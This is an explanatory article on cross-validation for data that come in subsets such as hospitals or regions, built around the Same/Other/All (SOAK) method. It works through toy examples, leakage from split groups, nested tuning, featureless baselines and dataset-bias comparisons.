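# Same-subset and other-subset test error: cross-validation for measuring transfer to new groups of data

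## Test error, K-fold cross-validation and data that come in subsets

Cross-validation estimates how well a prediction rule will perform on data not used to fit it. The analyst sets some rows aside, fits the rule to the rest, scores it on the rows set aside, and repeats this until every row has been set aside once. The ordinary form shuffles all the data together first, which is fine if the rule will be used on more data from the same mixture. Often, though, the data come from particular hospitals, rivers or survey years, and the people who gathered them want to use the rule at another hospital or in a later year.

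In one family of designs for this case, the analyst picks test rows from one subset of the data, trains one model on that same subset and another on the remaining subsets, and compares their errors on those test rows. The fullest version is SOAK, which Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Same/Other/All K-Fold Cross-Validation*.

### Training rows, test rows and loss

In supervised learning, each row of data pairs inputs $x$, such as a patient's lab values or the colours of a satellite pixel, with a known output $y$. A learning algorithm takes a set of these rows, the training set, and returns a function $f$ that gives a prediction $f(x)$ for any new input. A loss $L(y, f(x))$ measures how wrong a single prediction is. It is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, while for numerical outputs it is often the squared difference between $y$ and $f(x)$.

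The quantity of interest is the expected loss over the cases the function will meet in use,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where the pair $(X, Y)$ comes from the distribution of those cases. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial, call this the generalisation risk. Nobody can compute it, because nobody holds all the future cases. The test error stands in for it: the average loss over a test set, meaning rows kept out of training.

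Error on the training rows doesn't measure how well a rule predicts new cases. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, gives each case the label of the most similar training row. For a training row, that is the row itself, so the training error is zero however badly the rule predicts new cases.

### Twelve rows and three folds

Here is an invented table of twelve patients, six from hospital A and six from hospital B. The input is one machine reading. Hospital B's machine reads exactly 10 units higher than A's for the same patient. The prediction rule is nearest neighbour, with the rows split at random into $K = 3$ folds of four.

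| Row | Hospital | Reading | True state | Fold | Nearest reading outside the fold | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | healthy | 1 | 11 | healthy |
| 2 | A | 11 | healthy | 2 | 10 | healthy |
| 3 | A | 13 | healthy | 3 | 11 | healthy |
| 4 | A | 16 | ill | 3 | 17 | ill |
| 5 | A | 17 | ill | 2 | 16 and 18 | ill |
| 6 | A | 18 | ill | 3 | 17 | ill |
| 7 | B | 20 | healthy | 1 | 18 | ill (wrong) |
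| 8 | B | 21 | healthy | 1 | 23 | healthy |
| 9 | B | 23 | healthy | 2 | 21 | healthy |
| 10 | B | 26 | ill | 3 | 27 | ill |
| 11 | B | 27 | ill | 1 | 26 and 28 | ill |
| 12 | B | 28 | ill | 2 | 27 | ill |

In round one, the eight rows of folds 2 and 3 are the training set and the four rows of fold 1 are the test set. Row 7 goes wrong, so the test error for this round is 1/4. In round two, fold 2 is the test set and folds 1 and 3 train the rule, with no mistakes. Round three tests on fold 3, again with no mistakes. Each row has now had exactly one prediction from a rule fitted without it, and the cross-validation estimate is the average loss over all twelve, 1/12 or about 8%. In symbols, with $I_k$ for the rows of fold $k$ and $f_{-k}$ for the function trained on everything outside fold $k$,

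$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in I_k} L\big(y_i, f_{-k}(x_i)\big).$$

The three rounds fit three different functions, so the estimate describes the learning procedure more than any one fitted rule. Each round also trains on fewer rows than the final rule will, which tends to make the estimated error slightly too high. A larger $K$ reduces this difference but requires more fits. For independent rows, Baygin and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 folds.

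### When rows are not independent and identically distributed

Hocking and colleagues write the target of ordinary K-fold cross-validation as the expected loss when training and test rows both come from the same distribution $D$. This assumes that the rows are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every row comes from the same source, with the same relation of output to input. "Independent" means that knowing one row gives no extra information about another.

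A third hospital, C, might have a machine that reads 5 units higher than A's. Six patients like those at A would then have readings of 15, 16 and 18 (healthy) and 21, 22 and 23 (ill). Nearest neighbour trained on all twelve rows above misclassifies all six, because C's healthy patients have readings close to those of A's ill patients, and C's ill patients have readings close to those of B's healthy patients. The error at C is 100%, compared with the cross-validation estimate of 8%. That estimate was calculated correctly, but it applies only to future patients of A and B, because every training set contained rows from both hospitals.

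The gap between same-subset and other-subset performance varies widely in practice. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which describes a system that predicts antibiotic resistance before the laboratory culture is ready, reports that models trained only on Stanford patients carried over unevenly to three other hospitals. A model trained on all four hospitals had a median AUROC of 0.765 across 28 combinations of antibiotic and hospital (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one). The paper notes that this figure covers hospitals represented in training and does not measure transfer to an absent one. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) left out one of five hospitals at a time and found a gap between internal and external performance for four of the five. By contrast, *Saga* (2026), a model of the course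 of disease in cancer patients, lost only 0.026 to 0.030 on each of three performance measures at new medical centres. A shift between hospitals is likely enough to be worth checking for, but its size has to be measured.

Independence fails in a different way. Twenty brainwave segments from one person resemble each other more than segments from twenty people do. Baygin and colleagues give a rough correction for this: $N$ rows in clusters of average size $m$, with correlation $\rho$ within a cluster, carry about as much information as

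$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent rows. With 600 segments, 20 per person and $\rho = 0.6$, that comes to about 48.

### Subset, group, stratum and fold

The Arizona trees data, one of Hocking and colleagues' examples, show why these problems need different terms. The task is to label each of 5,956 pixels from satellite images around Flagstaff as tree or not tree. People made the labels by drawing 189 polygons across three regions and giving all the pixels in a polygon the same label. Only 674 of the pixels, about 11%, are trees. *Using subset with group and stratum*, in the documentation for Hocking and colleagues' R package mlr3resampling, gives each of these features its own role.

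| Term | In the tree data | Effect on the split |
|---|---|---|
| Subset | A region: north-east, north-west or south | One region supplies the test rows; the choice of training regions is what the analyst varies |
| Group | A polygon | All its pixels go into the same fold |
| Stratum | A combination of region and label, such as tree pixels in the south | Each fold gets roughly equal numbers from it |
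| Fold | One of K parts | Each takes one turn as test data |

In the mlr3resampling documentation, a random three-fold draw with no roles set split the pixels of 147 of the 189 polygons across two or three folds. Setting the polygon as the group reduced that number to zero but left the labels unevenly distributed. In one draw, the three folds held 183, 229 and 262 tree pixels. Adding the label as a stratum gave counts of 225, 224 and 225.

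Keeping groups whole can conflict with balancing strata across folds. One polygon has 1,478 pixels, none of them trees, and it filled a whole fold by itself in a five-fold draw with groups but no strata. A test set with no trees can't show how well a model detects them. *Resampling Algorithms for 'mlr3' Framework* (Hocking, 2026), the package manual, therefore treats whole groups as a hard constraint and balanced strata as a goal. Finding the best assignment would mean trying every way of placing groups in folds, so the software places them one at a time, each in the fold where it least upsets the balance. This can't make up for a shortage of polygons. In the southern region, two of the three folds have only one non-tree polygon each, so their error rates rest on very little evidence about land without trees.

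### Leakage through split groups

If pixels from one polygon are in both the training and test data, the model can score well by recognising the polygon. This is a form of leakage, because the model has information in testing that it would lack in use. According to *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), a review by Roberts and colleagues found that random folds seriously underestimate error whenever rows depend on one another.

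Abdi and Wang (2025), in *Forest tree species classification and entropy-derived uncertainty mapping using extreme gradient boosting*, compared several ways of splitting 24,138 pixels from forest plots in southern Sweden. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.93 when they split pixels at random and 0.68 when they kept all pixels from a plot on the same side of the split. They attributed the lower score to a shortage of pixels for rare species. Aspen had only 203 pixels from 46 plots, so leakage may not account for the whole drop. They chose a third split, by 60-metre square blocks of land, which gave 0.82. But they had widened some plots to a radius of 30 metres, and a grid of 60-metre blocks can divide a plot of that size, so some leakage may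 well remain in the 0.82.

Keeping each group whole when splitting the data is necessary for a valid estimate of test error, but that estimate may not hold for groups from elsewhere. Karasiak, Dejoux and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial dependence between training and test sets*, trained a model to tell coniferous from broadleaf forest in the French department of Hérault. Two-fold cross-validation, with each forest stand entirely in either the training or the test set, gave 93.7% accuracy. The full Hérault model then got 80.4% in neighbouring Tarn and 82.2% in Aveyron. Neither training-set size nor leakage within stands can explain the drop, since the cross-validated models learned from only half of the stands and were tested on the other half. The cross-validation estimated accuracy on new stands in Hérault, which were often close to training stands.

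Cross-validation inside Hérault came much closer, at 82.1%, when Karasiak and colleagues also removed all training stands within about 20 kilometres of the test stand. The agreement is probably partly due to the choice of departments, because the dominant species in Tarn and Aveyron also grow in Hérault. If the neighbouring forests had held other species, no distance rule applied within Hérault could have revealed it. Measuring transfer to a new region requires test rows from a region absent from training.

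*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) cites an argument by Wadoux and colleagues that spatial cross-validation is the wrong method for judging a map's accuracy, and may be too pessimistic when the labelled points are a probability sample of the mapped area. The argument is reasonable for a map of Hérault made from points all over Hérault, since that map never has to work in Tarn. The Kathmandu study reports scores with and without spatial separation and treats them as bounds. When the intended use is clear, it is better to choose the split that matches it.

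### Tuning stays inside the training set

Most learning algorithms have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour method. Analysts usually try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out rows. Those rows can't also be the test rows, because the lowest of many error estimates is partly luck and tends to understate the error on new data.

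The remedy is to split the training data again. Hocking and colleagues call the two parts of the full data the train and test sets, and the two parts of the train set the subtrain and validation sets. In round one of the twelve-row example, folds 2 and 3 provide eight rows for training. The analyst splits those eight into subtrain and validation rows, fits the rule with one neighbour and with three on the subtrain rows, and compares the two fits on the validation rows. The analyst then refits the rule with the better setting on all eight rows and uses it once to predict fold 1. In round two, the analyst chooses again from scratch and may select a different setting.

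Any other step that learns from the data, including the selection of inputs, should also use only the training set. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed dataset of 60 patients, 10,000 columns of random noise and random labels. Selecting the columns that look most predictive across all 60 patients before cross-validation gives 93.3% accuracy, even though there is nothing to learn. Repeating the selection within each training set gives 51.7%, which is close to chance.

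Groups also need to stay whole in the inner split, or the search will favour settings that help the model recognise groups. Abdi and Wang tuned their model with folds that balanced the species, but they don't describe keeping each plot's pixels in the same fold. The F1 score was 0.94 on the tuning folds and 0.82 on the separate validation blocks.

The package manual describes an option to ignore subsets in the inner split. Tuning then selects settings that give low error on the mixture of subsets in the training set. These settings may not be best for a subset outside that mixture.

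### Two practical questions

Someone with data in subsets usually wants to know whether a model trained on the data in hand will predict accurately on a new subset. Hocking and colleagues have sonar images from four rivers in Mississippi and want to find gravel and rock where Gulf sturgeon could spawn. If a model trained on three rivers predicts accurately for the fourth, nobody needs to label the bed of every river by hand. They also have satellite images of four Canadian forest fires and want to know whether a model trained on these can identify burned land in the next fire.

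The other question is whether to pool the subsets for training. The same authors have survey answers about children from 2019 and 2020, and want to predict which children have an autism diagnosis. If the two years follow the same pattern, a model trained on both has more rows from which to detect weak associations. If the patterns differ, adding the 2019 rows may make predictions for 2020 worse. Data from another subset can be too different to replace the local rows but still similar enough to be worth adding to them.

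## The Same, Other and All training sets

For each set of test rows, SOAK fits one model on the subset those rows come from (Same), one on all the other subsets (Other), and one on all the subsets together (All). Comparing Other with Same measures transfer, and comparing All with Same shows whether pooling the subsets helps.

### The sets and the loop

Hocking and colleagues start from $N$ rows and attach two labels to each row $i$: its subset $s_i$, a whole number from 1 to $S$, and its fold $k_i$, from 1 to $K$. The subset comes with the data. The analyst draws the folds at random, usually with the subset as a stratum. For test subset $\sigma$ and fold $\kappa$, the four sets are:

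| Set | Notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Test | $\{i : k_i = \kappa,\ s_i = \sigma\}$ | Rows of the test subset in the current fold |
| Same | $\{i : k_i \neq \kappa,\ s_i = \sigma\}$ | Rows of the test subset in the other folds |
| Other | $\{i : k_i \neq \kappa,\ s_i \neq \sigma\}$ | Rows of the other subsets in the other folds |
| All | $\{i : k_i \neq \kappa\}$ | Rows of every subset in the other folds |

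Same and Other have no rows in common, and together they make up All. Other leaves out fold $\kappa$ even though it contains no rows from the test subset. As a result, every subset contributes about the same fraction of its rows, $(K-1)/K$, and a group that spans two subsets, such as the records of a patient treated at two hospitals, stays on one side of the split.

The procedure is a loop:

1. Assign every row to a fold, keeping groups whole.
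2. Pick a test subset $\sigma$ and a fold $\kappa$, and set aside the rows that belong to both.
3. Fit the learning algorithm, including any tuning, separately on the Same, Other and All training sets.
4. Predict the test rows with each model and record its average loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every combination of subset and fold.
6. For each test subset, average the Other–Same and All–Same differences over the $K$ folds.

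All three models in a fold predict the same rows, so the analyst can subtract one model's error from another's in each fold. Hocking and colleagues analyze these differences with a paired t-test, which requires errors matched by fold.

The training sets can differ a lot in size. mlr3resampling's documentation has an example with 300 rows in subset A, 600 in B and 1,200 in C. With three folds, the sizes are:

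| Test subset | Test rows per fold | Same | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| B | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| C | 400 | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |

The Other model for A learns from six times as many rows as the Same model, which can lower its error even if individual rows from A are more relevant.

The twelve patients from hospitals A and B, whose machines differ by 10 units, are few enough to run the loop by hand with the nearest-neighbour rule. With B as the test subset and fold 1 as the test fold, the test readings are 20 and 21 (healthy) and 27 (ill). The Same model has B's readings of 23 (healthy), 26 and 28 (both ill), and gets all three right. The Other model has five of A's patients. The nearest reading to every test patient is A's 18, which belongs to an ill patient, so the model calls all three ill and gets two wrong. The All model has all eight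 of these training rows and makes one mistake, on the patient with a reading of 20. Over all folds, the mistakes come to:

| Test subset | Same | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Hospital B | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Half of the patients at each hospital are ill, so calling everyone healthy would also give three mistakes out of six. A model trained on one hospital's patients is therefore no use at the other, and the 8% error from ordinary cross-validation doesn't show this.

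### The three expected losses

Each average over folds estimates an expected loss. Write $D$ for the distribution of the combined data and $D \mid s=\sigma$ for the part of it that belongs to subset $\sigma$. Hocking and colleagues give the three quantities as

$$R_{\text{Same}}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test} \sim D \mid s=\sigma}\big[L\big(y, f_{\text{train} \sim D \mid s=\sigma}(x)\big)\big],$$

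$$R_{\text{Other}}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test} \sim D \mid s=\sigma}\big[L\big(y, f_{\text{train} \sim D \mid s\neq\sigma}(x)\big)\big],$$

$$R_{\text{All}}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test} \sim D \mid s=\sigma}\big[L\big(y, f_{\text{train} \sim D}(x)\big)\big].$$

The test distribution is the same in all three and only the source of the training rows changes.

Ordinary K-fold cross-validation is the case $S = 1$. With a single subset, no row satisfies $s_i \neq \sigma$, so Other is empty and All is identical to Same, which leaves one error per fold. If the analyst names no subset column, the software treats the data as one subset and produces only the Same splits.

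Pooled cross-validation is also contained in SOAK when there are several subsets. The All training set doesn't depend on $\sigma$, so it is the set that ordinary cross-validation would use for that fold. If subset $\sigma$ has $n_\sigma$ rows, then

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{\sigma=1}^{S} \frac{n_\sigma}{N}\, R_{\text{All}}(\sigma).$$

A small subset has little weight in this average, however badly the model predicts it.

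### Alice and Bob

Hocking's package manual includes a simulated data set for which the three errors are easy to calculate. The input $x$ is uniform between −2 and 2. Alice's output is $-x^2$ and Bob's is $+x^2$, each with added noise of standard deviation 0.5. The manual calls this pattern "impossible". In its "easy" counterpart, both people's outputs follow $x^2$.

The manual's code draws 80 rows. For the calculation, we assume far more rows, half from each person, and a learner flexible enough to recover the average output at every value of $x$. The loss is squared error. We need only the noise variance, $0.5^2 = 0.25$, and the average of $x^4$ over the interval, $16/5 = 3.2$.

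With Alice as the test subset, the Same model learns $-x^2$, which is correct, and only the noise is left. Its error is 0.25. The Other model learns Bob's curve, $+x^2$, and is off by $2x^2$ at every point. Its error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2x^2)^2\big] + 0.25 = 4 \times 3.2 + 0.25 = 13.05.$$

For the All model, half of the training outputs near any $x$ lie around $-x^2$ and half around $+x^2$. Their average is zero, so the model predicts zero everywhere and is off by $x^2$:

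$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^2)^2\big] + 0.25 = 3.2 + 0.25 = 3.45.$$

The errors for Bob are the same by symmetry. When both people follow $x^2$, every model learns the right curve and all three errors are 0.25. With only 80 rows and three folds, the Same and Other models would each have about 27 training rows and the All model about 53, so the All model should have a slightly lower error in the easy version.

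### When Bob has nine-tenths of the data

Another version in the manual has 8,000 rows, of which 800 are Alice's and 7,200 are Bob's. In the impossible pattern, the All model now learns

$$0.9x^2 - 0.1x^2 = 0.8x^2.$$

This is off by $0.2x^2$ for Bob, which gives an error of $0.04 \times 3.2 + 0.25 \approx 0.38$. For Alice it is off by $1.8x^2$, which gives an error of $3.24 \times 3.2 + 0.25 \approx 10.62$.

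| Pattern and shares | Test subset | Same | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, equal shares | Alice or Bob | 0.25 | 13.05 | 3.45 |
| Opposite, Bob 90% | Bob | 0.25 | 13.05 | 0.38 |
| Opposite, Bob 90% | Alice | 0.25 | 13.05 | 10.62 |
| Both $x^2$, any shares | Alice or Bob | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Pooled cross-validation would give an error of $0.9 \times 0.38 + 0.1 \times 10.62 \approx 1.40$. Always predicting the overall mean of the pooled data gives an error of 2.31, so an analyst would conclude that the model has learned something useful. That is true for Bob, but the model's predictions for Alice have the wrong sign.

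The relation between the two differences is simple here. If the test subset makes up a share $w$ of the training rows, then

$$R_{\text{All}} - R_{\text{Same}} = (1-w)^2\,\big(R_{\text{Other}} - R_{\text{Same}}\big).$$

When two subsets have the same distribution of inputs, error is measured as squared error and data are ample, pooling raises test error a little for a large subset and a lot for a small one, even though each subset's pattern differs from the other's by the same amount. The All–Same difference therefore depends on the subsets' proportions in the collected data as well as on how different the subsets are.

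### Reading the two differences

Hocking's slides *Same vs. other cross-validation in supervised machine learning* (2024) describe what to expect in two clear-cut cases. If the subsets are alike, All should be the most accurate because it has the most rows, and the order of Same and Other should depend on their sizes. If the subsets are different, Same should be the most accurate, followed by All and then Other. Different combinations can also occur.

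| Other–Same | All–Same | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative | Negative | The subsets share a pattern that the algorithm can learn, and it benefits from more rows. |
| About zero | About zero | Either the pattern transfers and the local rows are already sufficient, or none of the models has learned anything. |
| Positive | Negative | Rows from elsewhere can't replace local rows, but they are worth adding. |
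| Positive | About zero | Local rows are necessary and the others make little difference. The algorithm may be able to fit both patterns at once, or the test subset may dominate the pool. |
| Positive | Positive | The patterns conflict for this algorithm. A separate model for the test subset is better. |
| Negative | Zero or positive | A shared pattern doesn't easily explain this. Variation between folds is the first thing to check. |

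"About zero" means small compared with the variation across folds. The table does not account for training-set size, which alone can make the Other–Same difference positive or negative.

A second simulation shows how Other can fail completely while All does nearly as well as Same. In mlr3resampling's *Older resamplers*, a guide to earlier versions of the software, two people each label 100 messages as spam or not spam. Each message has two numerical features. For one person, the first feature is three standard deviations higher in spam and the second is noise. For the other person, the two features are reversed.

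A Same model can label a message as spam if the relevant feature is above 1.5, and would be wrong about 7% of the time. An Other model is wrong half the time because it relies on the feature that is noise for the test person. An All model can label a message as spam if either feature is above 1.5, which gives an error rate of about 10% for each person, calculated from the normal distribution. The decision tree in the guide showed the same pattern, with All almost as accurate as Same and Other no better than guessing.

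The difference between Alice's and Bob's curves is more damaging because they require opposite predictions at the same $x$, which no single function of $x$ can give. Training on one spam pattern alone helps just as little with predicting the other, but one rule can fit both. A large Other–Same difference therefore doesn't show that pooling will do harm.

### The featureless baseline

The analyst also needs to run a featureless baseline, which ignores the inputs and predicts the most frequent class or the mean label in its training rows. Suppose the Same model has an error of 10% and the Other model 30%, a difference of 20 points. If the baseline has an error of 50%, much of the pattern has transferred. But if the baseline's error is also 30%, the Other model is no better than ignoring the inputs, even though the difference is still 20 points.

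The baseline is also needed when the differences are zero. In the easy version, Alice and Bob both follow $x^2$. The best straight line is flat, at the mean of $4/3$, because the curve is symmetric around zero. Its error is 1.67 for Same, Other and All, so both differences are zero. The featureless baseline also has an error of 1.67, so the line has learned nothing from $x$ that could be transferred. Without the baseline, the zero differences could be mistaken for perfect transfer.

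A featureless predictor still learns one thing from its training rows, which is their mean or most frequent class, so its error also depends on where those rows come from. These are the errors on Alice's rows in the impossible pattern with equal shares:

| Training rows | Flexible learner | Featureless baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| Other | 13.05 | 8.78 |
| All | 3.45 | 3.45 |

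The flexible learner does no better than the baseline on the All rows, because the two patterns cancel out. It does much worse than the baseline on the Other rows, because it has learned how Bob's output changes with $x$ and Alice's changes in the opposite direction. According to the package manual, Other can be "just as bad as featureless baseline" when patterns differ, but this example shows that it can be worse.

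The choice of baseline matters when only the level of the output differs. Suppose Alice follows $x^2$ and Bob follows $x^2 + 3$. The Other model for Alice has the right shape but is 3 too high, so its error is $9 + 0.25 = 9.25$. This beats the mean of Bob's rows, which has an error of 10.67, so the model has learned something about $x$ that applies to Alice. But the mean of Alice's own rows has an error of only 1.67. Comparing the Other model with a baseline fitted to the Other rows tests whether the relation between input and output transfers. A baseline fitted to the Same rows is more useful for deciding whether to collect a few local labels.

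When one class is rare, a model that always predicts the common class can have a low error rate and still be useless. In the Arizona tree data, for example, calling every pixel "not tree" is wrong for only 11% of pixels. Hocking's slides therefore also use AUROC, which is 0.5 for a constant prediction whatever the class proportions. A score clearly below 0.5 means that the model tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. The Other and All models did this on one of the four Mississippi rivers.

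### The result belongs to the algorithm as well as the data

Hocking and colleagues describe SOAK as measuring the similarity of "learnable/predictable patterns". Whether a pattern is learnable depends on the algorithm, so different algorithms can give different results on the same rows.

Suppose Alice's inputs all lie between −2 and 0, Bob's all lie between 0 and 2, and the outputs for both follow $x^2$. A regression tree divides the range of $x$ into intervals and predicts the average training output in each. A tree trained on Bob's data puts every negative $x$ in its lowest interval, where it predicts an output close to zero, so its error on Alice's data is about 3.45. A regression with an $x^2$ term, trained on the same rows, recovers the curve and extends it to negative values, with an error of 0.25. From the same data, an analyst would report no transfer from Bob to Alice using the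 tree and perfect transfer using the regression.

The choice of inputs can have a similar effect. Hocking and colleagues left the subset column out of the inputs in their experiments, but they note that an analyst could include it. If the flexible learner's inputs identify each row as Alice's or Bob's, the All model can fit a separate curve for each person, and its error in the impossible pattern falls from 3.45 to 0.25. The Other model does not improve, because all of its training rows come from one person.

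Real data show the same dependence. When Hocking and colleagues pooled two collections of handwritten digits, a linear model's error went up and a convolutional neural network's went down. The linear model's result alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the two collections are too different to combine. Researchers should name the algorithm, the inputs and the number of training rows when they report whether combining data helps.

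### Subsets can differ and still be worth pooling

Statisticians call subsets homogeneous if they follow the same distribution, and can test for this using methods such as Pearson's chi-squared test and Cochran's Q test. Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2024) point out in *SOAK*, the preprint of their paper, that homogeneity is a stronger condition than the one they want to measure, because combining heterogeneous subsets may still improve predictions.

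The reason is a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's outputs no longer depend on $x$. Each is a constant plus noise of variance $v = 0.25$, and the two constants differ by $\delta = 0.1$. The algorithm predicts the mean of its training rows, with $n$ rows from each person. The expected errors, beyond the unavoidable noise, are

$$\text{Same: } \frac{v}{n}, \qquad \text{Other: } \delta^2 + \frac{v}{n}, \qquad \text{All: } \frac{\delta^2}{4} + \frac{v}{2n}.$$

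Adding the other person's rows shifts the prediction $\delta/2$ away from the right value, but averaging over twice as many rows halves the variance. All predicts better than Same when $\delta^2 < 2v/n$, which here means fewer than 50 rows per person.

| Training rows per person | Same | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0.0225 | 0.0088 |
| 200 | 0.0013 | 0.0113 | 0.0031 |

Pooling helps with 20 rows but hurts with 200, even though the two distributions are the same in both cases and Other is worse than Same at 20 rows. With enough rows, a test of homogeneity would reject the hypothesis that $\delta$ is zero, but whether to pool also depends on the noise and the number of local rows. In this example, pooling never adds more than 0.0025 to the error, about 1% of the noise.

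Work on combining medical and biological studies has found a similar threshold for a related choice. *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning* (Guan, Parmigiani and Patil, 2019) compares one linear regression fitted to all the studies together with an ensemble, which fits a separate model to each study and combines their predictions. Merging had the lower error when the relation between inputs and output was fairly similar across studies. The ensemble was better beyond a certain amount of variation, for which the paper derives formulas. *Multi-Study Boosting* (2022) derives such a transition point for boosting, a method that builds a predictor step by step from simple ones, in the case where the simple ones are linear. An ensemble isn't the same as SOAK's Same model, so neither paper's formulas give the point at which All becomes more accurate than Same. But both results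 support pooling studies that differ moderately.

Distributions can also differ in ways that do little harm to prediction. If Bob's inputs cluster around zero and Alice's are spread evenly from −2 to 2, a test on the inputs will detect a difference. But if the curve is the same for both people and there is ample data, including enough of Bob's rows near the ends of the range, the Other model still predicts as well as the Same model. In the impossible pattern, the inputs have identical distributions, so a test on the inputs alone would not detect the problem.

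Some measures of similarity are closer to SOAK because they also use a loss. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, describes a family that compares the lowest expected loss any decision can achieve on an even mixture of two distributions with the lowest achievable on each separately. If the decision is the choice of a prediction function, Alice and Bob's opposite curves give 3.45 for the mixture and 0.25 for each person, the same as for All and Same. But these measures assume the best possible decision for a known distribution, so the loss on the mixture can never be lower than the average of the separate losses. They would not show the gain from pooling in the 20-row example, because that gain comes from having too few rows to estimate a mean precisely.

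## What the error on a held-out subset should be compared with

Many studies train a model on every subset but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each subset. This design, called leave-one-subset-out, fits only Other models. It estimates how well a model predicts for a subset it has never seen, but it doesn't show why the error is high or low. An error of 30% at a new hospital could mean that the model learned something that holds only at the old hospitals, or that no model could do better with the new hospital's patients and tests.

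Researchers compare the error on a held-out subset with different reference errors. Some use the model's error on new rows from the subsets it was trained on. Others use the error from pooled cross-validation. A few train a second model on other rows of the held-out subset, called a Same model, and test both models on the same rows. These references can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the original model transfers to the held-out subset.

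### One error and three references

Suppose hospitals A and B have equally many patients, half of them ill, and enough data for a flexible learner to find the best rule. Every patient takes two blood tests, which make mistakes independently of each other. A model trained at A has an error of 30% at B. Here are two situations that would produce this result:

- **B is harder.** The first test is right for 95% of patients at A but only 70% at B. The second test is no better than a coin toss at either hospital.
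- **B has a better test.** The first test is right for 70% of patients at both hospitals. The second is a coin toss at A but right for 95% of patients at B.

| Error | B is harder | B has a better test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at A, tested at B (Other) | 30% | 30% |
| Trained at A, tested on new patients at A | 5% | 30% |
| Pooled cross-validation | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| Trained at B, tested at B (Same) | 30% | 5% |

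When B is harder, every model learns to rely on the first test, and a model trained at B does no better there than one trained at A, so the pattern has transferred perfectly. But the error at B of the model trained at A is 25 points higher than its error at A and 12.5 points higher than the error in pooled cross-validation, so comparing it with either would wrongly suggest that transfer had failed.

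When B has a second, better test, the model trained at A does not learn to use it, because it does not help predictions at A. That model has a 30% error at both hospitals, so comparing its error at B with its error at A shows no problem. The Same model, trained at B, has a 5% error there, which shows that 25 points of the error at B were avoidable. The pooled error is also close to 30%, but for an unrelated reason. The pooled model relies on the second test for everyone, which gives an error of 5% at B and 50% at A.

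Writing $R_{\text{own}}$ for the model's error on its own training subsets, the first comparison splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{Other}} - R_{\text{own}} = \big(R_{\text{Other}} - R_{\text{Same}}\big) + \big(R_{\text{Same}} - R_{\text{own}}\big).$$

The first part is the Other–Same difference. The second compares two models, each predicting for the subset it was trained on, so it reflects how hard the subsets are. In the example, when B is harder, the first part is 0 points and the second is 25 points. When B has a better test, the first is 25 points and the second is −25 points.

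An analyst can remove the difference in difficulty from pooled cross-validation by counting only the errors on B's patients. This gives the All model's error at B, which is 30% in the first situation and 5% in the second, the same as for the Same model. But All and Same don't always agree, because

$$R_{\text{Other}} - R_{\text{All}} = \big(R_{\text{Other}} - R_{\text{Same}}\big) - \big(R_{\text{All}} - R_{\text{Same}}\big).$$

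The gap between Other and All is larger than the gap between Other and Same if pooling helps, and smaller if pooling does harm. Alice and Bob's opposite curves are an extreme case of harm. When Alice has a tenth of the data, her Other–Same gap is 12.80, but her Other–All gap is only 2.43 because the All model is almost as bad as the Other model.

The right reference depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know how far a pooled cross-validation result overstates performance at a new hospital should compare it with the Other error. Someone deciding whether to collect labels at the new hospital and train a local model needs the Same error. The error at the training hospitals is useful for warning staff at hospital B not to expect the accuracy reported from hospital A, whatever the cause of the drop.

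### Self and others in six photograph collections

Computer vision researchers were comparing these errors long before SOAK. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained two classifiers on each of six collections of labelled photographs, one to find images that contain a car and the other to find images that contain a person. Every classifier was trained on 500 images with the object and 2,000 without, so differences in training-set size can't explain the results. They then tested every classifier on every collection, using 50 images with the object and 1,000 without.

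Torralba and Efros scored each classifier by average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks the images containing the object at the top. A random ranking would score about 5% here. Their results form a grid with a row for each training collection and a column for each test collection. For each row, they compared the "self" score, from testing on the training collection, with the mean score on the other five.

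| Object and collection | Trained and tested here | Trained here, tested elsewhere | Trained elsewhere, tested here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 10.6 |
| Cars, PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 22.7 |
| People, PASCAL | 20.7 | 27.1 | 13.2 |
| People, ImageNet | 20.7 | 33.9 | 13.1 |
| Cars, mean of all six | 53.4 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The comparison along a row uses the model's score on its own training subset as the reference, so the scores being compared come from different test data. For people, this makes PASCAL appear to transfer very well, with an average score 31% higher on the other collections than on PASCAL itself. This happens because two of the other collections, Caltech-101 and MSRC, are easy. The PASCAL classifier scored 48.3 and 50.5 on those and between 11 and 14 on the other three.

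Reading down a column keeps the test images fixed and compares models trained on other collections with the model trained on the same collection as the images. On PASCAL's images of people, classifiers trained on the other collections averaged 13.2, against 20.7 for the one trained on PASCAL. For PASCAL cars, the drop is 7% along the row, where the model is fixed, and 36% down the column.

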